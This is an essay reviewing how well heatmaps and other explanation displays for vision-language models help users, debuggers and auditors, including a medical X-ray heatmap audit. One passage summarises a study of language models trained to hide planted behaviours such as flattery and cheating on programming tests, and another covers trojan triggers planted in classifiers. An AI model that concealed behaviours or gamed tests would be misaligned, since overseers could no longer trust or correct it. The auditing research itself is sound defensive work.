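Two things probably explain most of these good results. People can read the text in the box and see whether it answers the question, so they don't have to infer anything from the shape of a heatmap. And the model's final step uses only the box, whereas a Grad-CAM map might leave out something the model used. The study doesn't report how well people would have done with the document and the answer but no box, so it's unclear how much the box contributed. The design also lowers accuracy. On one standard set of document questions, CoExVQA scored 0.43 on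 a measure of text similarity, compared with 0.77 for the ordinary model it builds on.

People who can't see the image can't check the evidence. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, studied this situation, which blind users of vision-language models face every day. In one of their examples, a model wrongly answers that a photograph was taken at noon, citing the shadows and a clock on a building. This explanation sounds reasonable to someone who can't see the photograph.

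They therefore gave each written explanation a quality score that combines two checks. The first has another model list the visual details that the explanation mentions and look for each of them in the image. The second measures how strongly the explanation supports the model's answer compared with the alternatives:

$$S = \frac{\text{details confirmed}}{\text{details checked}}\times\frac{P(\text{answer})}{\sum_a P(a)}$$

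Here $P(a)$ is the probability, according to a separate language model, that the explanation implies answer $a$. In the example, half of the details were confirmed. The explanation supported "noon" with a probability of 0.98 and "afternoon" with 0.72. It hardly supported the other options, so the second factor was about 0.57. The final score was 0.29, which should make a reader doubt the answer.

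In the user study by He and colleagues, participants saw a question, an answer and an explanation, but not the image. For each of two sets of 100 questions, each condition had 30 participants and 300 judgements. On A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about photographs, adding the combined score raised participants' accuracy by 11.1 percentage points compared with the explanation alone. The rate at which they believed wrong answers fell by 15.4 points, and the rate at which they rejected correct ones fell by 5.3. Random scores didn't produce these gains, so the benefit didn't come merely from seeing a number.

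The study is good evidence that people can use a reliable score. It is weaker evidence about explanations, because every group saw an explanation. The score also comes largely from GPT-4o, which is given the image, so participants in effect got a second opinion from another model. Showing them GPT-4o's answer might have helped just as much. He et al. also left out all "unsure" responses and leave tests with blind and low-vision people to future work.

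### Making better decisions

People who spot more of a model's errors may not make better decisions, because they may also reject good advice or spend more time than the decision is worth. The relevant comparison is between people using the model with the display, people using the model without it, and the model alone.

In *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people and 11 experts to decide whether to accept an image classifier's label. On ordinary photographs, heatmaps were no more effective than showing people similar images from the training data. On dog breeds, which are harder to tell apart, people shown heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone.

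The automatic scores that researchers use to compare heatmap methods were also poor predictors of how much a method helped people. Colin and colleagues found the same. A heatmap that does well on a deletion test may still be useless, because a person who already knows where the dog is in an image learns little from seeing it highlighted.

Interaction has not solved this so far. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations on Human-AI Decision Making*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) let people change a model's inputs and see how its prediction changed, much as LVLM-Interpret lets users repaint a shirt. The tasks were predicting whether a defendant would reoffend and guessing a person's profession from a short biography. People found the AI's assistance more useful with interactive explanations, but their decisions improved little, and the explanations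 may have reinforced some of their biases. Neither task involved images, but the result probably applies at least partly to people who edit photographs without a plan.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the most realistic experiment. In it, 457 clinicians in the United States read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. They sometimes saw a model's predictions, and sometimes Grad-CAM heatmaps as well. Some of the models were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in the very old.

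| Help from the model | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no heatmap | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model, with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps showed the biased models relying on irrelevant parts of the X-ray, so in principle the clinicians had the evidence they needed to ignore the predictions. But the heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the experiment can't rule out that heatmaps undo a good part of the harm, but it gives no evidence that they reliably do. This matters for any law that relies on human oversight to catch a model's errors.

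The clinicians saw each case once, in an online survey, and two thirds of them didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased. Training might well change the result, since the crowd workers in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study improved a lot after feedback on only 50 examples. It would be worth testing whether clinicians make better use of a biased model's heatmaps after seeing the model fail a few times.

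### Why people misread displays

People who see a heatmap on the object they expected may conclude that the model reasoned soundly. This is a common account, but Zhao and colleagues' participants judged only whether a map captured the object, so it is still a guess that people who accept the map also trust the answer.

If people do reason this way, some heatmaps will make the mistake very easy. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, found that methods applied to CLIP and similar models often highlight a dog when the user asks for "cat". They trace this to the similarity between the vectors for the two words. If a method is linear in the text vector, and $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors for "cat" and "dog", its maps satisfy

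$$V_{\text{cat}} = \cos\theta\,V_{\text{dog}} + V_{\text{rest}}$$

where $V_{\text{rest}}$ comes from the part of "cat" that has nothing in common with "dog". The cosine is rarely small. Across all pairs of the 1,000 class names in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, it averages 0.59 and never falls below 0.097. Suppose it is 0.6 and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is close to zero for a picture of a dog. The map for "cat" is then the map for "dog" at 60% of its strength, and software that stretches each map to its own range will draw the two identically. A user who wrongly believed that the animal was a cat would see the heatmap settle on it and feel reassured. The equation is only approximate for some popular methods, such as relevance maps, which discard negative values.

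The same habit can lead people to reject a good answer. *GLIMPSE* (2025), a paper on explaining vision-language models, gives an example in which the model correctly answers a question about a sports scene using the surface and lines of the court, while people look at the players. The court is good evidence, but a viewer who expected to see the players highlighted might conclude that the model had guessed.

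Viewers may also take a sharp, compact attention map as a sign that the answer is reliable. Mann and colleagues found no relationship between sharpness and reliability, and they advise against presenting sharpness to users as a reason to trust a model, particularly in medicine. They didn't test how people interpret sharpness.

The medical experiment doesn't fit this account well. If clinicians judged the models by where the heatmaps fell, maps on irrelevant parts of the X-ray should have made them doubt the models, but mostly they didn't. Perhaps the clinicians paid little attention to the maps, or didn't know how to interpret a bright area outside the lungs. A direct test would keep the image and the answer the same, place the heatmap on the expected object for some people and elsewhere for others, and compare how many in each group accept the answer.

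Another account is confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention in a footnote that when they tried their own tasks, they found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues attribute people's belief in explanations of wrong predictions to confirmation bias. Their 60% figure can't establish this alone, because people might have accepted just as many wrong predictions without an explanation.

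*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) provides more direct evidence. It compared people who made decisions alone, with a model's predictions, or with predictions and explanations of which features mattered. Lay people played an investment game, and estate agents and other property professionals priced apartments. The explanations changed how people thought about the task, but more readily when the explanations matched existing beliefs, so some misconceptions persisted or grew. The same could easily happen with heatmaps over images. Researchers could test this by asking people to write down which parts of an image they think the model used before showing them the map, then checking whether they examine the map less critically when it matches their guess.

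People may also trust a display because it looks technical. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 about two popular tools that chart which features a model relies on. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, yet many trusted them, in some cases because the tools were publicly available and widely used. The tools were made for tables of data with named columns, and a heatmap from one attention head in layer 19 is probably no easier to interpret. The study found misplaced trust among professionals, but it didn't vary how technical the charts looked, so it can't show that their appearance was the cause.

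Eiband, Buschek and colleagues came closer to testing this in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They found that explanations with no real information led to about as much trust as genuine ones, which suggests that people respond partly to the mere presence of an explanation. These explanations were written, though, and a heatmap with no real information may not have the same effect.

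He and colleagues tested whether the name of a score matters by showing people the same numbers under different labels, such as a generic "AI confidence" or the name of the wrong quality check. The labels hardly affected accuracy, but how closely the numbers tracked the model's correctness accounted for about 60% of the differences in accuracy between the scores they compared. So the participants weren't simply impressed by a technical label, at least when the display gave them a number they could act on.

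## Testing the tools for debugging

A developer who sees a model give a wrong answer still doesn't know what is wrong with the model. To fix it, the developer has to notice that there is a fault, find the cause, repair it, and confirm that the repair worked.

Displays can help most with noticing faults, because accuracy tests can miss a fault completely. Suppose a shop's logo is in the corner of every photograph of a yellow shirt, in both the training and the test data. A model that answers "yellow" whenever it detects the logo will get a perfect score on those photographs. A heatmap that highlights the logo could reveal the shortcut before it causes an error. The motivation for using explanations in debugging, according to *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021), is that they can expose models that are right for the wrong reasons.

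A display can help a developer find the cause of an error by narrowing the search to a region of the image, a layer or a feature. It helps less with the repair, unless it identifies something the developer can change. Confirming the repair requires new measurements. A heatmap that no longer highlights the logo is weak evidence that the answers no longer depend on it. Pasting the logo onto other photographs and checking whether the answers change is a much better test.

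*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) covers the last three tasks for image classifiers. In ImageNet, photographs of freight cars often show graffiti, and models learn to associate the two. The paper took seven classes with known shortcuts of this kind, found the responsible features inside the model, ablated them and measured the model again. It reports that the model relied less on the shortcuts and kept its accuracy. It didn't test noticing, because earlier work had already listed the seven classes. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) addresses noticing. It automatically searches for concepts that a model relies on but that rarely occur with the class in unbiased images. The published examples are for freight cars and hummingbirds, and two examples aren't enough to estimate how many shortcuts the method misses.

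### MultiViz and the swapped colours

Liang and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that MultiViz helps with debugging. In the first, ten people sorted a model's errors by the stage at which it had failed: perceiving the image or the text, connecting the two, or making a prediction from what it had perceived. Five people used MultiViz and five worked without it, with 20 examples per setting. On CLEVR, a set of questions about simple geometric scenes, agreement was 0.05 without MultiViz and 0.67 with it. On VQA 2.0, the figures were 0.14 and 0.60. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.72 without MultiViz and 4.12 with it on CLEVR, and 2.15 and 4.21 on VQA 2.0.

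As with the feature names, there were no true labels to check the answers against. The comparison also favoured MultiViz, because people without a display had no information about the inside of the model and could do little more than guess. MultiViz also presents its output in much the same stages that people had to choose from, which would make its users' answers more alike whether or not they were right.

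The second piece of evidence is a real fault that MultiViz helped find in LXMERT. Liang and colleagues selected the five neurons in the second-to-last layer that were most active on the model's errors, and three people inspected them with MultiViz. Two of the five neurons consistently responded to questions about colour. The model answered only 5.5% of blue-related questions correctly, and these questions accounted for 8.8% of all its errors. The researchers then read the source code and found that a widely used version of the software swapped the red and blue channels when it prepared images for the model.

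The 5.5% figure slightly understates how well the model recognised blue, because it covers all questions where "blue" was either the correct answer or the model's answer. For example, if blue is the correct answer 100 times and the model answers "blue" 100 times, but only 10 of those answers are right, the measure gives 10 out of 190, or 5.3%, although the model recognised blue in 10% of cases. The fault was still serious, and finding it is better evidence that the tool helps with debugging than any agreement score.

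The bug was in the preparation of the image, before the model had processed anything, but Liang and colleagues conclude that MultiViz isolated it to the prediction stage, because the model seemed to find the right objects and then name the wrong colour. If five people had sorted these errors, they might all have chosen "prediction", which would count as perfect agreement even though they had the wrong cause.

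It's also unclear whether anyone needed a display to find this bug. Swapping the red and blue channels turns a typical orange (red 255, green 165, blue 0) into a light blue (0, 165, 255), while pure green, white and black stay the same. A table comparing the correct answers with the model's would have shown it mistaking orange for blue and blue for orange, a pattern that many people who work with image software would recognise. Nobody tested whether a table of errors grouped by question word or by answer would have helped people find the bug sooner.

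Liang and colleagues had first tried to fix the problem by using MultiViz to choose extra training examples, which helped more than adding examples at random. Such training could teach the model to compensate for the swapped colours without fixing the bug that swapped them. A developer who looked only at accuracy would then think the repair had worked, until someone corrected the software and the retrained model got its colours wrong again.

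*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested two simpler tools, both algorithms that group a model's errors by similarity. Fifteen people looked at groups of photographs in which a model had failed to detect an object, and described where they thought the model did badly. The researchers checked 180 of these descriptions against new photographs. People were more likely to be right when they saw the algorithms' groups than when they saw a random sample of errors.

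The number of photographs in a group that fitted a person's description was not significantly related to whether the description was correct, and different people often described the same group differently. So a coherent gallery with a sensible name can mislead people here too.

### Faults planted on purpose

Researchers can plant a fault in a model so that they know what a debugging tool should find. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of fault in image classifiers and checked whether heatmaps revealed them. For the first, they trained a model on images of birds against a sky and dogs against a bamboo forest. The model then classified images of the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned to rely on the background.

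Most of the heatmaps highlighted the background. The researchers compared each map with one that marked only the background, using structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look (1 means identical). Most of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second target, but that target was partly built from each method's own map of the empty background, so a high score on it is weaker evidence.

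The heatmaps did worse on the other faults:

- **Wrong labels.** The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels. Maps for a mislabelled photograph looked much the same whether the model had learned the right label or the wrong one, with similarities from 0.73 to 0.99.
- **Lost weights.** Guided backpropagation failed the randomisation test again, as did several similar methods.
- **Unfamiliar images.** A model trained on handwritten digits received pictures of clothes. Its plain gradient maps had a similarity of 0.70 to those of a model trained on clothes, but the two models' rankings of the pixels were unrelated (a correlation of 0.001). A person comparing the maps by eye could easily miss this.

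In one study, 54 people acted as quality testers and rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5 on whether they would recommend them for sale. For the model with the background shortcut, the median rating was 2 with two kinds of heatmap and 3 with the third. Most participants noticed that the heatmap did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the model. Participants rejected the models with the other faults more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, so for those faults a list of predictions would probably have served them just as well as the heatmaps.

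### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

A developer who already suspects the logo can test for it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case, in which the user doesn't know what to look for. They planted a spurious signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. To check whether a model relied on the signal, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class trained with the signal. They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time and normal if it happened less than 10%.

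When an image contained the tag, the heatmaps highlighted it both for the faulty models and for models that did not use it. The table shows how similar each method's maps were to a map marking only the tag, for dog-breed recognition.

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Model that ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

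With plain gradients, the healthy model looked slightly more faulty than the faulty one. The difference between the two models was clearer on hand X-rays (0.67 against 0.46 for integrated gradients), so the problem depends on the task. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

The researchers also compared the faulty model's maps with the normal model's on images without the tag, to measure what a user might see there. They conclude that the maps did not reveal the shortcut. The figures are hard to interpret. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the two models' maps was only 0.32 to 0.42, so the maps did differ. But two normal models trained separately might differ just as much, and a developer usually has only one model to look at.

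Their user study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Among those who had not been warned about possible shortcuts, the median rating for the faulty model was 4 out of 5 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The healthy model also got a 4 without an explanation, and 4, 4 and 3 with the three explanations. So heatmaps made people a little more doubtful about the faulty model, a slightly better result than the paper's title suggests. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so these participants did not clearly reject the model. Among those who had been warned, only one method brought the median down to 2. That method measures how much a prediction depends on a concept chosen in advance, so it can't help a user who has no idea what the fault might be.

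The abstract of *Auditing Visualizations* by Denain and Steinhardt (2022) reports that visualisations could identify models with starkly abnormal behaviour, but were poor at revealing subtler faults and often failed to single out the images that triggered them.

### Detection rates for hidden triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) directly measured how many people found the fault, which ratings don't show. They planted 12 triggers, known as trojans, in an image classifier. Some were small stickers, such as a smiley face that made the model label an image "bullfrog". Others were whole-image styles, such as a jaguar pattern. The rest were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which might make the model label a photograph "cicada".

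The first test made the task easier for 16 heatmap methods by applying them to images that already contained the sticker they had to locate. Most did little or no better than a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the model.

They then tested nine methods that generate pictures of what triggers a given answer, so the user doesn't need an image that contains the trigger. For each method, 100 people saw the pictures and chose the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People did better than that with the best methods, but no method led them to the right answer more than half the time on average. People did best when shown the pictures from all nine methods together, though not by a significant margin. No method worked for the style triggers, which change the whole image. Developers wouldn't have a list of eight options, so real detection rates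 would probably be lower. But these methods may do better on less artificial faults than answering "cicada" whenever an image contains a fork.

### Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens

The closest recent equivalent for displays of internal representations is a study of text models, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). It planted 14 hidden behaviours in language models, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring one country's interests, and trained the models not to admit to them. Variations in the training produced 56 models. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

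The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens provided little benefit on any type of model. The best tool, which reached 58.0%, used a second model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, and needed no access to the target model's internals.

Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. For one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed it features related to AI governance. The figure was 15 of 16 for two tools that needed no internal access. In another case, the model cheated on programming tests. The autoencoder showed the agent a directly relevant feature, for the input and output formats of programming problems, but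 the agent still asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

The experiment is a limited test of these displays. The software read the models' internal states on 50 generic prompts, which may not reveal a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. A heatmap tool has the same problem if the user never opens a photograph containing the logo. The scoring also counted a set of ten guesses as a success if any one was right, so false alarms were not penalised. Finally, a person might have found the programming feature more or less informative than the agent did.

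Recent work on vision-language models has concentrated on finding natural shortcuts automatically. *SpurLens* (2025) detects misleading cues, including those that make a model report objects that aren't there. *SPELUNKA* (2026) looks for unanticipated associations without requiring the user to specify a classification task, and notes that unknown or invisible artefacts are still a challenge for existing approaches. These methods could be very useful to a developer, but there seems to be no published experiment in which people use an interactive display to look for a planted fault in a vision-language model.

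### A trial for an interactive display

Such a trial needs two versions of a model like LLaVA, trained on the same questions about clothes. In the faulty version's training data, a small shop logo appears in most photographs where the answer is "yellow" and in few others. In the healthy version's data, the logo appears equally often with every colour. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers paste the logo into new photographs and count how often each version's answer changes to "yellow". The cut-offs that Adebayo and colleagues used in 2022, at least 85% for the faulty version and at most 10% for the healthy one, would be reasonable here.

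Each participant examines both models in random order, without knowing whether either has a fault. The participants are split into five groups.

| Group | What participants get |
|---|---|
| No display | Photographs, questions, correct answers and the model's answers |
| Error table | The same, plus accuracy by question word, by answer and by objects in the photograph |
| Static heatmap | The same as the first group, plus one relevance map for each answer |
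| Interactive tool | The same as the first group, plus a tool for browsing words, layers and heads |
| Interactive tool with wrong maps | The same tool, but with maps from a third model that has no shortcut |

All five groups should be able to edit a photograph and ask the model about it again, since this doesn't require seeing the model's internals. Otherwise, researchers would credit the display with discoveries that came from editing.

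Comparing the interactive tool with the error table shows whether the tool is worth using. Comparing it with the wrong maps shows whether the content of the maps matters, because both groups get the same buttons and have the same reasons to look closely at each photograph. If the group with the wrong maps finds the logo just as often, the content of the maps contributes nothing. If it does worse, the wrong maps may have misled people even if the correct ones didn't help, so the researchers should also check that people do better with the real tool than with no display.

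The choice of photographs can determine whether participants find the shortcut using the error table. If they see the logo only on yellow shirts, the shortcut causes no errors and can't show up in the table. If they also see the logo on blue and green shirts that the model calls yellow, they have a good chance of finding the shortcut. Both situations occur in practice, so the researchers should test both and report the results separately.

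The main outcome is whether the participant correctly diagnoses the fault. The participant writes down what triggers it and what it does to the answer, and two people who don't know which group the participant was in score the description. A description that names something other than the logo may still be correct, because the model may have real faults that nobody planted. The method used by Johnson and colleagues works well for checking these descriptions. The researchers collect new photographs that fit the description and check whether the model's accuracy on them is lower than usual by a set margin, for example 20 percentage points.

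False alarms matter as much as detections. Suppose one group finds the fault in 60% of the faulty models but also reports a fault in 50% of the healthy ones, and another group's rates are 40% and 10%. The first group detects more faults, but its reports are very weak evidence of whether a model is faulty.

The researchers should also record how long each diagnosis takes, and their analysis of these times should include people who never find the fault. Participants should also state how likely they think their diagnosis is to be right. The Brier score is the squared difference between this probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. A wrong diagnosis scores 0.81 if the person was 90% sure and 0.36 if they were 60% sure, so people score better if they recognise when they are guessing.

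### How many people the trial needs

Suppose 40% of people find the fault with the error table and 60% find it with the interactive tool. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(z_{0.975}+z_{0.80})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.24+0.24)}{0.2^2} \approx 94.2$$

which means about 95 people, or 475 for all five groups. This assumes that the researchers choose one main comparison beforehand. If they want to make four comparisons and correct for that by dividing the significance level by four, they need about 134 people per group.

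Most published studies are much smaller. For four of them, the table uses the same formula to give the chance that a trial with the same group sizes would detect the difference between 40% and 60%.

| Study | People per group | Chance of detecting 40% against 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, error analysis | 5 | Under 10% |
| Alipour and colleagues | 15 | About 20% |
| He and colleagues | 30 | About 35% |
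| Casper and colleagues | 100 | About 82% |

The formula overestimates what very small groups can detect. With five people in each group, Fisher's exact test gives a significant result only if the groups differ by at least four successes, such as five against one. If the true success rates are 40% and 60%, a difference that large occurs about 5% of the time. The 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues had 54 participants, too few for this comparison even if they had been split into only two groups.

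The studies in the table had other aims, and some collected many judgements from each person, so their small size isn't necessarily a flaw. Small groups are also enough when an effect is very large. If a tool raised detection from 20% to 80%, about 13 people per group would be enough. But a null result from a small study is very weak evidence that there is no effect, and a small study that does find a significant effect will usually overestimate its size.

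### When experts are scarce

A large trial would be hard to run because few people can interpret an attention head in layer 19, and hardly any research group could recruit 475 of them. Crowd workers could make up the groups that use an error table or a static heatmap, but their results wouldn't be a fair test of a tool made for specialists.

Researchers can get more from each expert by having them examine several models. Ten diagnoses from one person aren't worth as much as one diagnosis each from ten people, because a person who is good at this will tend to succeed repeatedly. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two results from the same person, then $m$ diagnoses from that person are worth

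$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten models and a correlation of 0.2, each expert counts as about 3.6 people, so 27 experts per group would be enough. The gains level off quickly. With the same correlation, no expert can ever count as more than five people, so each group would need at least 19 experts even if they had unlimited patience. Having every expert use two of the tools, on different models, usually reduces the number further, because each person then serves as their own comparison.

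An expert who has found a logo in one model will look for logos in the next, so a repeated trial needs a series of different known faults. Besides the logo, these could include a telltale background, a slight blur, swapped colour channels and a tendency to copy colour words from the question. Another model could answer with a colour word written in the picture instead of the shirt's colour. Sheta and colleagues have built suitable pictures for testing this fault, such as the word "white" in yellow letters on a blue background, though they made them for a different purpose. Some of the models should have no fault, and the experts should not know how many.

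Testing a series of faults would be worthwhile even if experts were plentiful, because a trial with one fault and 1,000 people produces a precise result for that fault but almost no information about others. Casper and colleagues recruited 1,000 people, but they acknowledge that their results may depend on having used only 12 triggers. On a fixed budget, once each group has a few dozen people, adding faults is probably better than adding more people.

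AI agents are another way around the shortage. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that an agent can repeat an audit from scratch, which a person who already knows the answer can't do. Their agent examined every model 16 times with each tool. Agents could cheaply weed out tools that reveal nothing useful about a planted fault. They can't replace the experts in the final trial, because the diagnoses that matter are those of the people who will use the display, and an agent may read a heatmap quite differently from a person.

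## Testing the tools for accountability

Suppose a university uses a vision-language model to check webcam pictures during an online exam. The model gets a picture of one student and the question "Is the student using a phone?" It answers "yes", and the university voids her paper. When she complains, the university sends her a heatmap with a bright spot on the object in her right hand. She says the object was a calculator, which the exam rules allowed.

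A developer looking at the same heatmap could edit the picture, run the model again and discard their interpretation if it turned out to be wrong. The student can't run the model and had no say in the choice of method. She doesn't know whether the university looked at ten other maps before choosing this one, and both the university and its software supplier would like her to accept the decision. A misleading map would waste some of a developer's time, but it could lead to the student losing her degree, with no loss to the people who sent it to her.

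### What the display has to prove

The university claims that the model answered "yes" because of the object. To support this, it has to show that hiding or replacing the object changes the answer, and that hiding an equally large area elsewhere does not. It also has to give the student's expert everything needed to reproduce the map: the original image file, the exact version of the model, the wording of the question and the software settings. If the supplier has since updated the model and deleted the old version, nobody can check the map.

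The map also has to be reliable when someone wants it to look reassuring. That person could alter the picture or the model, but it is easier to draw many maps and send the most reassuring one. The university should therefore record every map it made for the case, along with the settings of the one it sent. It should also state the limits of its claim, because a map of one answer does not show how often the model mistakes calculators for phones.

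Trials that test debugging tools by planting a fault in a model assume that whoever supplies the display wants the user to find the fault. A trial for accountability would need an extra group of users, whose displays come from someone paid to make the faulty model look sound. If this group finds the fault much less often than the other groups, the party being examined should not produce the displays.

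### An audit of chest X-ray heatmaps

The July 2026 paper *Attention Without Grounding* is a good example of how to check such displays. It tested heatmaps from Google's medical vision-language model MedGemma-4B, the radiology model LLaVA-RAD and the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers used three versions of MedGemma: the base model and two they had fine-tuned to give the same answer however a question is worded. One fine-tuning changed layers 15 to 19 and the other changed all 34. A fourth model, the X-ray specialist CheXagent, doesn't expose its attention weights, so the researchers could only test it by hiding parts of the image.

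The study also included two ordinary image classifiers for chest X-rays, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, with Grad-CAM maps. These were positive controls, cases where a fair test should give a good result. If their maps had also failed, the tests might have been too strict.

The first test used 637 X-rays from the PadChest dataset, on which radiologists had drawn boxes around the findings. The researchers averaged MedGemma's attention over the heads of layers 10 to 20, kept the tenth of the patches with the most attention, and measured their overlap with the radiologists' box and with control boxes. The base model scored 0.037 for the radiologists' box, 0.042 for the same box shifted, 0.052 for a random box far away and 0.048 for a box of random size. The interval around the first figure (0.031 to 0.044) includes the shifted box's score, so that difference may be noise, but the attention clearly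 didn't overlap more with the finding than with the control boxes. Other layers showed the same pattern.

The second test used 643 samples from CheXlocalize, in which radiologists had outlined the findings pixel by pixel. The researchers calculated what share of each heatmap's total score lay inside the outline. The best result for the vision-language models was 21.4%, for attention in the fully fine-tuned MedGemma, compared with about 15% when they shuffled the maps.

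The third test was the only one that measured what the answers depended on. The software covered each of 256 patches in turn, in a 16 by 16 grid, and recorded how far the model's margin for its answer fell. The researchers then compared the ranking of the patches by attention with their ranking by effect, using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of patch $i$ and $n$ is the number of patches. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if they are exactly reversed and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table also gives the share of attention and the share of the occlusion effect inside the radiologists' box.

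| Model | Correlation of attention with effect (95% interval) | Attention inside the box | Occlusion effect inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, base | −0.098 (−0.121 to −0.075) | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma, layers 15–19 fine-tuned | −0.050 (−0.071 to −0.030) | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 (−0.190 to −0.146) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (8 by 8 grid) | −0.117 (−0.130 to −0.104) | 19.8% | 3.1% |
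| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 (+0.117 to +0.156) | 6.6% | 0.5% |

For MedGemma and Qwen3-VL, patches with more attention had slightly less effect on the answer. The relationship is very weak: a correlation of −0.098 accounts for about 1% of the variation in the ranks. The attention map is therefore better described as uninformative about the answer than as pointing away from the evidence. Five other methods, including integrated gradients, did no better on the base model, where their correlations with the absolute size of the effect ranged from −0.276 to +0.010.

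LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation in the table, but this does not show that its heatmap is faithful. The model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so hiding one patch could hardly affect the answer. Spearman's correlation can still be positive because it uses only the ranking of the effects. If four patches have attention weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and hiding them lowers the margin by 0.004, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001, the correlation is a perfect 1, although none of these changes could affect an answer with a margin of 3. An auditor should therefore check whether a model uses the image at all before checking whether the heatmap shows which parts it uses.

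The fine-tuned MedGemma would be a problem for a hospital that judged heatmaps by eye. On CheXlocalize, the brightest point of the attention map fell inside the radiologists' outline in 7.2% of cases for the base model and 42.9% after full fine-tuning. A supplier could honestly present this as a big improvement, even though the map's correlation with the occlusion effect did not improve and up to 77.9% of the fine-tuned model's answers were the same without the image.

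### How much the audit proves

The classifiers' results only partly support the paper's argument that the tests must be sound because both classifiers passed them. On average, 20.9% of DenseNet's map fell inside the outlines, slightly less than the best MedGemma result. Its brightest point fell inside the outline 12.5 percentage points more often than with shuffled maps, compared with 17.1 points for one version of MedGemma using a method that combines attention and gradients. The classifiers' maps beat shuffled ones, but some of MedGemma's do too, so the 22% figure is weak evidence that vision-language models are worse. The paper also does not report either classifier's correlation with occlusion, so the most important of the three tests has no positive control.

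The negative correlations also didn't reappear on a second dataset. On 300 questions from VinDr-CXR, another set of X-rays with boxes drawn by radiologists, the correlations for the three versions of MedGemma were +0.061, +0.061 and +0.053. These are about as useless to someone reading a heatmap as the negative ones, but an auditor should report the correlation as close to zero, with a sign that depends on the data, rather than as negative.

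Like other occlusion tests, this one also depends on the patch size and the filler. A patch in a 16 by 16 grid is large compared with a small nodule but covers only part of an enlarged heart, so the test could miss a model's reliance on the heart. The grey filler probably doesn't explain the result, because the researchers found no positive correlation with any of the other fillers they tried.

The first two tests also assume that the right evidence lies inside the radiologists' marks, which isn't always true. To judge whether a heart is enlarged, a radiologist compares its width with that of the chest, so the edges of the rib cage are valid evidence even though they fall outside the marked area. A model that used them would score badly on both tests, even though it could be reasoning correctly.

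CheXagent's results depended heavily on the dataset. In PadChest, hiding the radiologists' box changed the model's margin about as much as hiding a random region of the same size (a difference of 0.038, with an interval that includes zero). In VinDr-CXR, hiding the box had a much larger effect than hiding a random region, with a difference of 0.568 for a grey filler and 0.692 for a blurred one. If a supplier reported only the VinDr-CXR results, they would be accurate but might not hold in the buyer's hospital.

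Despite these weaknesses, the audit is enough to reject MedGemma's attention maps as evidence for a diagnosis. Anyone relying on the maps would need to show a clear positive relationship between them and what the model's answer depends on, and neither dataset has one.

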